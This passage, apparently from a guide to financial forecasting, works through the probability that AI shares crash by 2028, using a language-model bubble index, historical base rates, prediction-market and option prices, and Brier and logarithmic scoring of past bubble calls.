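In November 2026, Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge published an estimate that drew far more attention than any price test. They used language models to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. According to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), about 468,000 of these substantively discussed financial markets, and the models scored each one for signs of speculation, such as particular financial indicators and the intensity of the stories told about an investment. The researchers combined the scores into an index and fed it into three statistical models that weight the scores differently.

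One of these, a dynamic factor model, treats the many scores as reflections of a few hidden quantities that change over time. It gave a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 92% for the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a summary by the Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The two other models gave about 40%.

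A 97% probability of a bubble means odds of 32 to 1 in favour, while 40% means odds of 3 to 2 against. These odds differ by a factor of almost fifty, though all three models use the same articles. Headlines mostly reported the highest figure. A forecaster who uses the study should report all three figures and explain any preference for one.

### How well does the index recognise bubbles?

The researchers checked the index against 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com boom and the housing boom before 2008. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish report on the study, gives the result. In 74% of comparisons, the index was higher in a month during a bubble than in a normal month. If the index were useless, the figure would be 50%. For the dot-com boom alone it was 94%. (Wilkins describes the 94%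 as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, but it appears to be this share of comparisons.)

So the index contains real information about past bubbles, but in about one comparison in four, a normal month scored higher. Twenty-two bubbles are also a small sample and, like the lists of famous innovations, leave out forgotten episodes. A language model may also have an unfair advantage with famous bubbles. If it was trained on modern text, which describes the collapse of internet shares in 2000, it may score an article from 1999 as more bubble-like for that reason. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing names and dates, or by using a model trained only on older text.

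The 2026 figure has a further weakness, because the articles cover only 1843 to 2013. Sputnik reports that the researchers extended the index to September 2026 but doesn't explain how. If they switched to other publications or another kind of data after 2013, the readings for 2000 and 2026 may not be on the same scale, and comparing 97% with 92% would mean little. None of the 22 bubbles falls in the extended period, so nobody has checked the index against a known bubble there.

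### The press cries wolf

Grotteria and his colleagues also estimated that the articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months. Collapses actually followed 5.7% of the time. Over 170 years, or 340 half-years, that is a difference between 68 expected crashes and about 19 real ones. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes a *Financial Times* column on the study, which adds that the implied probability never fell below 12%. Even that minimum is about twice the actual average rate.

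*The Economist* printed bubble warnings in every month of those 170 years, so one alarming article is hardly evidence of a bubble. Grotteria, quoted by Wilkins, says that "the press cries wolf all the time" and that readers should ask whether it is louder than usual. According to Sputnik, crashes followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%.

The rule may be weaker than it sounds, because Sputnik gives neither the number of such cases nor how soon the crashes came. If there were only four cases, a crash after every one would still be compatible with a true crash rate of 40%. If there was no deadline, the rule would almost certainly hold, since every stock market crashes eventually. Techkoll mentions a more precise result, that high readings preceded lower returns on the Nasdaq over the following 12 to 24 months. The Nasdaq index dates only from 1971, so this result covers about four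 decades before 2013 and probably depends heavily on the dot-com boom.

### From a bubble to a crash

The 97% is the probability that a bubble existed in September 2026, not that shares would crash. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out this difference, and Techkoll reports that the researchers do too. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), on London Business School's website, nonetheless carries a summary that urges leaders to prepare for a crash. Because Grotteria co-wrote the study, readers could easily take this warning as its finding.

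The timing also limits how much credit the index deserves. AI shares peaked on 6 October, the study appeared in November, and the fall was already obvious when Krugman described the plunge on 23 November. The September reading doesn't count as a forecast of the October fall because it was published in November. It could still prove to be a successful forecast of a worse fall, since the Nasdaq-100 had lost only 13% by 4 December.

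Like the price tests, the index can't distinguish explosive growth in profits from explosive growth in hope. Journalists write excitedly about a new technology whether its profits are real or imagined, and they write more about bubbles after prices have risen quickly. Part of the index may therefore repeat information already in the price run-up, and a forecaster who treats the two as separate evidence would count some of it twice.

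A later reading close to its long-run average, while AI shares stayed near their peak, would count against a bubble. A low reading after a crash would not be evidence either way, because there would be no crash left to warn about. The September 2026 reading also tests the index itself. If the AI basket never falls 40% below its peak by the end of September 2028, two years after the reading, the highest bubble probability the dynamic factor model is reported to have given will not have been followed by a crash. The index's defenders could reply that the bubble was real and deflated slowly, as some bubbles do, so anyone who relies on the 97% should say in advance whether they would accept that explanation.

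## Turn the evidence into a probability

A forecaster now needs to turn several base rates and many warning signs into one probability. The complete question is whether ten AI shares will together close 40% or more below their peak by 29 December 2028 and still be at least 25% down a year later.

Nobody publishes a price for that basket, so the forecaster first has to add up ten closing prices. Four of the ten companies make or design chips, and chip shares have fallen hardest. The PHLX Semiconductor index closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026). On 4 December, a day after topping 10,000, it fell 6.4%, which left it about 29% below that October close (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). Nvidia traded at about $139 the same afternoon, 42% below its October high of $240 (Ivanov, *Nasdaq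 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*, 2026). The Nasdaq-100 was down only 13%.

The worked example assumes that the basket is 25% below its peak. If the peak was 100, the basket stands at 75 and has to lose another 20% to reach 60.

### Choose a base rate

Greenwood and colleagues' crash rates depend on how far an industry has outperformed the market. The chip index rose about 150% from near 5,200 in early October 2024 to its October 2026 level, while the S&P 500 rose roughly 36%. Their crash rate for a lead of more than 100 percentage points is 53%.

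EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) puts the index at 7,083.13 at the end of 2025, only about 70% higher than two years earlier. The index therefore crossed the threshold during 2026, so the two years in which a crash would count end in 2028, close to the question's deadline.

Chips aren't the main business of six of the ten companies, though, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 didn't come near the threshold. So the basket's rate should be between the 14% for any industry and the 53%. This forecast starts from 36%, the rate for industries that rose by at least 75% and beat the market by as much. Somebody with all ten price histories can replace that guess with the rate from the correct row. The 6.9% rate for national markets is too low for ten shares from one boom.

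### Spread the rate over time

A base rate for two years has to be converted before anyone compares it with a forecast for a few weeks. The simplest method assumes a constant hazard, which means that the chance of a crash in the next month is the same every month until a crash comes. If *P* is the chance over *n* months, the monthly hazard is

$$h = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$$

With *P* = 53% and *n* = 24, the chance of no crash in 24 months is 47%. The twenty-fourth root of 0.47 is 0.969, so *h* is about 3.1% a month. From 10 October to the end of 2026 is about 2.7 months, so the chance of a crash in that time is 1 − 0.969^2.7, or about 8%.

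On 10 October traders on Polymarket gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. The historical figure of 53% is higher mostly because it allows more time. Over the same period as Polymarket's question, it falls to 8%. Polymarket's question is also stricter than a single 40% fall because it requires three of six conditions, so the traders' 6% was, if anything, a little high.

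The same conversion helps in reading a market's price history. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026), a page on a cryptocurrency news site, recorded Polymarket's odds at 20.4% on 16 June. With six and a half months left, that is a hazard of about 3.5% a month. The 6% in October works out at 2.3% a month. Had traders kept the June hazard, the October odds would still have dropped to 9%. Most of the fall from 20% to 6% therefore came from having less time left, and only the last few points came from traders lowering their estimate of the hazard.

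A constant hazard is convenient, but it puts too much of the probability in the early months. In the 21 historical crashes, prices began to fall on average about five months after the industry met the run-up conditions, and then took more time to lose 40%. Here is an invented schedule that reflects this delay and still adds up to 53%.

| Months after the run-up | Chance that the crash comes in this half-year | Chance in this half-year if no crash has come yet | The same under a constant hazard |
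|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 7–12 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| 13–18 | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 19–24 | 13% | 22% | 17% |

On this schedule, a twelve-week forecast should be about 2% if made right after the run-up and about 12% if made a year later. The shape of the hazard can greatly change the answer to a question that ends within weeks. The basket question runs for almost 25 months, so neither the shape nor the extra month matters much.

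### Update on one warning

A warning sign's likelihood ratio is how many times as often it appears before a crash as before a continued rise. When the sign appears, a forecaster updates the probability of a crash by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting back.

The clearest sign available in December 2026 is that chip shares have already dropped by more than 20%. All 21 historical crashes included a fall of 20%, as any 40% fall must. Ten of the 19 industries that never crashed, or 53%, also fell by 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.53 = 1.9.

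The base rate of 36% means odds of 36 to 64, or 0.56. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of 1.07, which is a probability of 1.07 / 2.07 = 52%. As a check, the same calculation starting from 53% gives 68%, which matches the direct count of 21 crashes among the 31 industries that fell by 20%.

So a drop of this size is evidence, but weaker than it feels on the day, because half of the survivors went through one too. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) notes that chip shares had not fallen that much two months in a row since 2008. To use the comparison with 2008 as a forecast, you would need to know how often two such months in a row came before a recovery, and one earlier case isn't enough to estimate that.

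### Several warnings from the same prices

Ratios multiply only if the warnings are independent. Suppose prices accelerated before 60 of 100 crashes and 30 of 100 continued rises, and volatility jumped before the same number of each. Each warning then has a ratio of 2. If the two were independent, both would appear before 36 crashes (0.6 × 0.6) and 9 continued rises (0.3 × 0.3), for a joint ratio of 4. That would raise the forecast from 52% to 81%.

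But acceleration and volatility are both measured from the same prices, so they overlap. If both appeared before 54 of the crashes and 26 of the rises, the joint ratio would be only 2.1 and the forecast 69%, because volatility would add little to what acceleration already showed. If you then added an explosive-price alarm and a press index that climbs when prices climb, and counted each as a separate factor of 2, you could reach 95% while still knowing only that the price had risen a lot and then become volatile.

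The size of the run-up has also been used once already, to choose the row with the 36%. It can't be used again.

Heavy investment, which Arif and Sul found before crashes, deserves more weight because it comes from company accounts, though even this is partly a consequence of the boom. This forecast uses a combined ratio of 1.2 for investment, volatility, the price tests and the press index, which raises 52% to 56%. The 1.2 is a judgement, and I set it deliberately low.

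### What to make of prediction-market odds

Market odds are attractive as evidence because traders lose money if they are wrong, so it matters how much money is at stake. In June, Polymarket's question had $2.29 million in trading volume, which counts the same dollars each time they change hands. According to CryptoSlate's figures, only about $85,000 was still at stake, spread over 235 traders, with about $15,000 of standing offers to trade against. A relatively small trade could have moved the odds by several points.

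Some markets are even thinner. A contract on Nvidia's closing price for November had traded $102.50 in total when Thoelcke (2026) wrote *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*.

Long deadlines also distort prices, because a bet ties up the stake. In July, two-year American government bonds paid 4.36% a year, according to Saxo (2026). If a prediction site pays no interest, a buyer who is certain that a crash won't come within two years should still pay no more than about 92 cents for a NO contract that returns a dollar. That price implies an 8% chance of a crash, though the buyer thinks there is none. The effect is tiny for a question with a few weeks left. A NO bought at 94 cents on 10 October would have earned 6% by New Year.

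The most common mistake is to borrow odds from a question with different rules. Manifold's question about 2026 stood at 25% in March with 283 days to go, which also implies a hazard of about 3.1% a month. But it required only a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100, plus press reports blaming an AI bubble. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, put the index 20% below its October record during trading on 25 November. That met the price condition, so the outcome now depends on whether press reports blame an AI bubble. The question's odds are therefore weak evidence for the chance of a 40% fall by the end of 2028.

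Thoelcke also reports that traders' favoured outcome happened in 78.8% of 467 finished Nvidia markets. Whether that is a good result depends on the odds. If the favourites were priced at 79% on average, traders' confidence was justified, but if the average was 95%, they were badly overconfident.

No current market covers the basket question, so market odds serve only as a weak check on this forecast. Market odds in October implied a monthly risk similar to the one implied by the historical base rate.

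### What option prices imply

Far more money is at stake in options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share or fund at a fixed price, either on a set date or at any time until then, so it works as insurance against a fall. A higher price for this insurance implies a higher probability of a fall, all else equal. Traders usually quote the price as implied volatility, the size of yearly price swings that would make the option's price fair.

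*How Likely is a Stock Market Crash?* (2025), a note from the investment firm Elm Wealth, shows how to turn evidence into a probability. In early December 2025, when the S&P 500 stood at 6,870, the firm wanted to estimate the chance of a 30% fall at some point within a year.

1. Find a one-year put with a strike price, the fixed selling price, about 30% below the index. The put at 4,800 cost 74 points, an implied volatility of 29.8%.
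2. Average that with the 18.8% for a put struck at the current level, which gives 24.3%.
3. Cut the result by a tenth, to 21.9%, because sellers of insurance charge more than the expected loss. Elm Wealth admits that the size of this cut is fuzzy.
4. Add an expected price rise for the year, here 4.5%.
5. Work out from a bell curve the chance of ending the year at least 30% down, which is 4%.
6. Double it, because for every path that touches the level and stays below, roughly one touches it and recovers. The answer is 8%.

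Without the adjustments for what investors charge for risk, the probability would have been 14%. The actual frequency over the past century was 7%. On 4 December 2026 the index closed at about 7,297, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The fall hadn't happened, as you'd expect under either 8% or 14%.

The price of a bet on a crash can overstate the chance of one. Suppose a contract pays $100 if shares crash and the true chance is 10%. People will pay more than $10 for it, because the money arrives when they have lost savings and perhaps a job. If they pay $15, someone who reads the price as a probability will put the chance at 15%.

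*Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* (Martin and Shi, 2025) studies how to remove this premium for single shares. This is difficult because options on Apple and on the S&P 500 give a crash chance for each, say 5%, but don't show whether the two would crash together. The paper's method reweights each outcome by the market's gross return, raised to a power that reflects how cautious investors are. Suppose the gross return is 0.70 in a crash (a 30% loss) and 1.02 otherwise (a 2% gain), and the power is 2. If Apple crashes only when the market does, its true chance of crashing is 2.4%. If it crashes only when the market doesn't, the chance is 5.1%. Most shares fall with the market, so the lower figure should be nearer the truth.

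Martin and Shi tested falls of 10%, 20% and 30% over periods from one month to a year, and the lower figure explained actual crashes better than the raw option price in all twelve combinations. The raw prices overstated the danger most in frightening times. A more elaborate model that combined option prices with fifteen facts about each company did worse. After 2008–09 it relied heavily on the raw prices because their pessimistic forecasts had just been right, and this made its later forecasts worse.

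December 2026 is a frightening time, so a forecaster should expect the price of crash insurance on AI shares to look alarming. It did in February too, when Fortune (2026) reported that insurance against a 10% drop in a Nasdaq-100 fund cost more, relative to bets on a rally, than at any time since March 2020. The index was 11% below its previous peak by March, but by October it had set a record. Li and Wang (2026), in *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, found that the extra price of crash insurance on a share, which used to predict weaker returns for that share over the next month, had no significant predictive power in 2023–2026.

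### Options on AI shares

The ten-share basket has no options, but chip funds do. In *Week of 7/20/2026*, a report from the options exchange Cboe, Xu (2026) put the one-month implied volatility of the chip fund SMH at 59% in July, the highest in a year and a record distance above the S&P 500's. At that volatility, the random-price formula used earlier for the basket gives a 19% chance that SMH falls 20% at some point within a month. Cutting the volatility by a tenth, as Elm Wealth does, lowers the chance to about 15%.

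That figure covers a single summer month. Volatility tends to settle down over two years, and the basket also holds less volatile companies than the chip fund does. The Nasdaq-100's volatility index was 28 that week. The table therefore uses volatilities of 30% and 40%, and shows the chance that the basket falls to 40% below its October peak within two years.

| Basket's current distance below its peak | Further fall needed | Volatility 30% | Volatility 40% |
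|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29% | 41% | 54% |
| 25% | 20% | 60% | 69% |
| 35% | 8% | 85% | 89% |

For a basket 25% down, this gives 60% or more, compared with 56% from the base rate and its updates. I trust the lower figure slightly more, if only because shares usually drift upwards and the formula assumes they don't. The bell curve also fits poorly with days like 23 November, when Nvidia rose 31% after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned from a brief departure. A forecaster could get a better number by looking up chip-fund puts that expire around the end of 2028 and using the volatility at the strike that matches the remaining fall.

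### How to weigh an expert's warning

An expert's warning also has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the expert warns before crashes divided by how often they warn in quiet years. Suppose one commentator warned before nine in ten crashes and in eight of ten quiet years. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so the warning raises a 52% forecast to 55%. A second commentator warned before only four in ten crashes, but in just one of ten quiet years. That ratio is 4, which raises the same forecast to 81%. The second commentator's warning is much stronger evidence, even though they missed more crashes.

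*The Economist*'s warnings appeared in every month for 170 years, so by this test their ratio is exactly 1 if you count only whether there was a warning. The survey of investors that Shiller started at Yale does little better. Elm Wealth reports that in July 2025, 30% of individual investors saw less than a 10% chance of a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 within six months. Investors are nearly always this worried, and the long-run average is also 30%.

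An opinion is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who has changed their mind. Lamont raised the alarm in June 2026 after arguing earlier that there was no AI bubble, so his warning counts for more than one from someone who has been bearish since 2015. Krugman's warning counts for less because he wrote it on 23 November, after the plunge had started, and a forecaster has already counted the plunge as evidence.

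Experts' incentives matter too. Mark Spitznagel runs a fund that sells protection against crashes. In an interview that Elm Wealth quotes, he said, "I do expect an 80% crash", but only after a huge rally. He gave no date, so either a rise or a fall in shares would fit his prediction. He may be right, but his prediction gives no reason to change a forecast for the end of 2028.

The same questions apply to optimistic forecasts. Thoelcke reports that on 2 November, Wall Street analysts' average target for Nvidia about a year ahead was $328.95, 58% above that day's price. In Stolborg and Greenwood's study, analysts expected large gains from ordinary shares too, so a high target is only weak evidence. Fund managers' pessimism was no more reliable. In a Bank of America survey of October 2025, cited in Manifold's question, 54% called AI shares a bubble, but the shares then rose for a year.

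Taken together, the public warnings of late 2026 get a ratio close to 1 here, and the forecast stays at 56%.

### The forecast

The 56% is the chance of a 40% fall, but the complete question also requires the fall to last. In the random-price model, a basket that has dropped from 100 to 60 has a 77% chance of still being below 75 a year later if volatility is 30%, and a 71% chance if it is 40%. If we take that chance as about 75%, the answer to the complete question is 0.56 × 0.75 = 42%.

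| Starting base rate | After the 20% fall (ratio 1.9) | After the other signs (ratio 1.2) | Complete question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| 36% | 52% | 56% | 42% |
| 53% | 68% | 72% | 54% |

A reasonable range is 30% to 50%, and a forecaster who has to publish a single number could write 40%. The choice of base rate changes the result most, from 20% to 54%, and that choice is a judgment about which past booms resemble this one. The 20% estimate in the top row is probably too low, since the ratio of 1.9 comes from volatile industries. In calmer industries, fewer of the survivors would have dropped by 20%, so the same drop would be stronger evidence of a crash.

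The assumed 25% drop matters almost as much, but anyone can check it in a few minutes. If the ten closing prices show a fall of less than 20%, the factor of 1.9 no longer applies and the middle row ends at 30%.

A forecaster should write down beforehand how far later news would move the probability. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably give investors an idea of their 2027 capital spending early in the new year. Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of a lasting crash at 40% thinks the four companies have a 30% chance of announcing a joint cut if the crash is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. A cut then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the forecast to 67%. No cut has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.9 and lowers it to 34%. Someone who would raise the forecast after a cut but leave it unchanged otherwise is counting only the evidence for a crash.

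Time passing is evidence too. If the basket reaches the end of 2027 without a 40% fall, with prices still about where they were in December 2026, then assuming a constant hazard, the forecast falls to about 24%. If the basket has set a new record, the old 20% fall no longer counts, and the forecaster should start again from the base rate for the time left.

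## Judge a prediction once its date has come

By the end of 2028, we will know whether the ten-share basket has closed 40% below its peak. That outcome alone won't show how good a forecast was, because a forecast that gave a 40% chance of a crash is compatible with either result. Analysts therefore score probabilities by how far they were from the outcome and compare the scores over many questions.

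### Two scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 40% forecast of a crash scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the crash comes and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the minus sign removed. The same forecast scores 0.92 if the crash comes and 0.51 if it doesn't (because it gave "no crash" a 60% chance). Lower is better for both.

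| Forecast of a crash | Brier, crash | Brier, no crash | Logarithmic, crash | Logarithmic, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 97% | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two scores differ most for people who are nearly certain. If someone raises a prediction from 97% to 100% and is wrong, the change adds only 0.06 to their Brier score for that prediction, but it makes their logarithmic score infinite, and their average stays infinite however well they predict afterwards. That is a fair penalty for claiming certainty, though many people prefer the Brier score because one mistake can't ruin a record.

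Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of a crash is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one who says 10% or 50% can expect a worse score of 0.25. Counting every forecast above 50% as a prediction of a crash, and then counting hits, doesn't reward accurate probabilities in this way, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast.

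### Why one question settles little

Suppose the true chance of a crash is 40%, a sceptic says 40%, and a defender of AI shares says 10%. If no crash comes, which has a 60% chance, the defender scores 0.01 and the sceptic 0.16. The defender will therefore probably look better despite giving the wrong probability. Over ten independent questions like this one, the sceptic has an 83% chance of the better total. Over about thirty, that chance rises to 96%.

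A forecaster can't ask thirty independent questions about one boom, but can ask several linked ones. Asking about the same event with different deadlines shows whether a forecaster expected it too soon. For example, one forecaster might give a crash a 10% chance by the end of 2026, 25% by the end of 2027 and 42% by the end of 2028, while another gives 60%, 65% and 70%. If the crash comes in mid-2028, the second forecaster does better on the last deadline, with a squared error of 0.09 against 0.34. Averaged over all three deadlines, the first does better, with 0.14 against 0.29, because the second had thought a crash likely by the end of 2026.

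Scoring forecasters on questions about different things shows whether they were right for the right reasons. The table scores two invented forecasters on predictions from earlier sections, assuming that share prices crash while AI companies keep selling and building.

| Prediction | Sceptic | Defender | Outcome | Sceptic's Brier score | Defender's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket falls 40% by the end of 2028 | 60% | 15% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.72 |
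| Anthropic's 2027 revenue is below $100 billion | 70% | 15% | No | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Capital spending drops 20% | 50% | 10% | No | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Write-downs reach $37 billion | 40% | 5% | No | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Average | | | | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The sceptic was right about share prices but wrong about the business. Their average score is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything, though a newspaper would call them vindicated. The four questions amount to fewer than four independent tests, because a collapse in revenue would probably lead to the spending cuts and write-downs too.

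### Shiller's warning of December 1996

On 3 December 1996 Shiller and the economist John Campbell told the board of the Federal Reserve that American shares were priced too high. The S&P 500 stood at 748. It doubled to 1,527 by March 2000 and then lost half its value.

Fama concludes that the warning had no predictive value. Greenwood and colleagues recount his argument that prices doubled after Shiller's warning, and that even at their 2003 low they were higher than when he gave it. Both claims are correct. The S&P 500's lowest close was 777, a few months earlier in October 2002.

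But the level of December 1996 is too easy a benchmark for shares, because a seller could have earned interest on the proceeds. The table compares $100 invested in the S&P 500 on the day of the warning, with dividends reinvested, to $100 invested in short-term government bills. The dollar amounts are approximate.

| Date | S&P 500 | $100 in shares | $100 in bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2000 | 1,527 | $215 | $117 |
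| 9 October 2002 | 777 | $113 | $129 |
| 29 December 2006 | 1,418 | $222 | $143 |
| 9 March 2009 | 677 | $111 | $152 |

Whether Shiller was right depends on which date in the table you use. The cautious saver was ahead at both market lows, but the shareholder was far ahead ten years after the warning.

Shiller's defenders say that valuation predicts long-run returns but cannot predict dates. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, since updated) takes this view of the ratio Shiller made famous, the price of shares relative to ten years of earnings. The claim may well hold on average across a century of data, but the 1996 warning gives it little support, because shares returned about 8% a year over the following ten years, which is not a poor return.

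A sentence with a date and a size would have settled the matter. Here are four that Shiller could have written in December 1996:

- "The S&P 500 will close 40% below its peak within two years." This would have failed.
- "It will close 40% below its peak by the end of 2002." This came true in July 2002.
- "It will close below 748 within ten years." This failed by 29 points.
- "It will return less than government bills over ten years." This failed by a wide margin.

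People credit Shiller if they have the 2002 wording in mind and dismiss him if they have one of the others, but he had committed to none of them. Under the two-year limit that Greenwood and colleagues set, his warning would be a miss, which seems harsh because he thought prices were wrong but made no claim about when they would correct.

The same defence is available today. By Landoni and Wang's figures, the S&P 500 cost 41 times its ten-year average earnings on 1 October 2026, up from 39 in November 2025. Someone who thinks this ratio predicts long-run returns could write, "Over the ten years to 4 December 2036, the S&P 500 with dividends will return less than 5.02% a year." The threshold is the yield on ten-year government bonds on 4 December 2026, as reported by Xinhua. If $100 in shares has grown to more than $163 by then, the prediction is wrong.

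### What AI shares did in 2026

American technology shares fell three times in 2026, and the South Korean market crashed. According to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 reached a low in spring, 12% below its October 2025 high. It set a new high on 2 June and had fallen 11% by 29 July. It then climbed to a record close of 31,224 on 6 October and fell again.

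South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, depends heavily on SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, which make memory chips for AI systems. On 13 July the KOSPI dropped 8.95% to 6,807, and SK hynix lost 15% (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*). On 28 July the index lost another 10.84% (Lee, 2026, *'Black Tuesday': Seoul stocks crash over 10% as chip rout deepens*). It closed the next day at 5,663 (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*). That is 24% below its close on 10 July, so it fell at least that far from its peak.

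CBS News's September headline about the AI bubble "leaking air" came before the Nasdaq-100's record but after the peak in chip shares. The PHLX Semiconductor index had reached 14,635 on 22 June and never regained that level.

November was much worse. The chip index lost 12.25% on 5 November and 10.73% on 20 November, according to Ehsan. *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a Chinese news flash, put the index at 8,847 when it was down 6% on 20 November, so it must have closed near 8,400 that day. *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 17.1% loss for the week, which implies almost the same close.

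| | Peak | Lowest level given here | Fall | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 31,224 (6 October) | Just under 25,000, during trading on 20 November | 20% | 26,895 (14% below peak) |
| PHLX Semiconductor | 14,635 (22 June) | About 8,400 (20 November) | 43% | 9,362 (36% below peak) |
| KOSPI | 7,476 or higher | 5,663 (29 July) | At least 24% | |
| Intel | $140.94 (22 June) | About $60 (2 November) | 57% | |

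The Nasdaq-100 passed the 15% threshold that one public question uses, closing 16% below its record on 24 November. It was down 20% only during trading, on 20 and 25 November. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) reported that American shares recovered most of their early losses on 25 November. The index therefore met a 20% threshold based on the day's low, but not one based on closing prices. It never came near a fall of 30% or 40%.

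The chip index passed all four thresholds, so it has crashed by the 40% standard. A study that uses month-end prices, as Greenwood and colleagues did, would probably miss the crash, because the index was back at 9,187 a week later. The starting date matters just as much. The fall to 8,400 was 36% when measured from the 6 October close instead of the June record. The complete question counts peaks only from 1 October, so a basket of only chip shares would not have met the question's 40% clause by 20 November.

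Even after a 43% crash, the chip index was 32% higher on 4 December than at the end of 2025, and the S&P 500 was up about 7%. People could therefore use the crash to defend a New Year's Day claim that chips were a bubble, or the 32% gain to dispute it.

### Which calls can be scored?

Very few of the well-known calls named a date and a size.

| Call | Date | Size | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
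| Bank of England, October 2025 | None | None | Nothing to score |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2025 | None | None | Nothing to score |
| Economists quoted by CBS News, September 2026 | None in the headline | None in the headline | Nothing to score |
| RAND's draft question | November 2026 | 30%, in shares it doesn't fully list | Depends on the shares |
| Manifold's question for 2026 | End of 2026 | 15% or 20% | Price condition met, press verdict open |
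| Manifold's X-date question | Ten dates | 35% in ten trading days | No for the two earliest dates |
| Remmelt and Marcus's bet | End of 2026 | Fixed revenue levels | No crash |

Landoni and Wang contrast two reports published in London on the same day. The Bank of England warned of elevated downside risk in shares, and Goldman Sachs argued that the market was not yet in a bubble. Both can be true, because a market can be fairly priced and still risky. A crash would not refute Goldman Sachs, because "not yet" allows a bubble to form later. The S&P 500 has risen about 8% since that day, which refutes neither claim.

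Each could have made a prediction that people could check. The Bank of England, for example, could have given a 30% chance that the Nasdaq-100 would close 20% below its peak within a year, when the usual chance was, say, 15%. The largest fall that year was 12%, so the bank would have scored 0.09, and somebody who gave the usual 15% would have scored 0.02. That result would have counted slightly against the warning, and it would have been useful if the bank issued such a number every year.

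The answer to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's draft question could depend on whether its "etc." includes Intel. On 2 November, the day before the American elections, Intel was down 57%, while the Nasdaq-100 was down only 10%.

Traders on Manifold's question for 2026 gave YES a 45% chance in December 2025 and 25% in March. If the press verdict is YES, those forecasts score 0.30 and 0.56, where lower is better. If it is NO, they score 0.20 and 0.06. The March traders will therefore look careless or shrewd depending on the press verdict, even if market prices are the same in both cases.

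Comparing forecasts made at different times can be unfair. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before 2026?* (Dumbledores_Army, 2024) opened in March 2024, and by late November 2025 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. That forecast took little skill with five weeks left, so it would be unfair to compare it with one from the month the question opened. Metaculus therefore lists a "spot scoring time" for each question, here three days after opening, and compares everyone's forecasts as of that moment.

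The clearest result comes from the bet between Remmelt and Marcus. They had settled on $5,000 against $25,000, which breaks even at a 16.7% chance of a crash. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

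Anthropic's revenue is far above its threshold, and OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year in November. Two of the three events have not happened, so Remmelt has lost, even though chip shares fell 43% just weeks earlier. He lost on more than a technicality, because he was wrong about the companies' finances.

Landoni and Wang describe a calculation that the investor Harris Kupperman made in August 2025. He spread $400 billion of data-centre spending over ten years and assumed that companies keep 25 cents of each dollar of revenue. They would need revenue of $160 billion a year to cover the wear on the assets and about $480 billion for a 20% return. He compared this with AI revenue of $15–20 billion a year, which Anthropic now earns in a quarter. His estimate of what the industry needs may still prove right, but it has no deadline. A reader in 2026 can say only that the gap has narrowed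 a lot for the 2025 spending, and that companies have since spent far more.

### Common mistakes in keeping score

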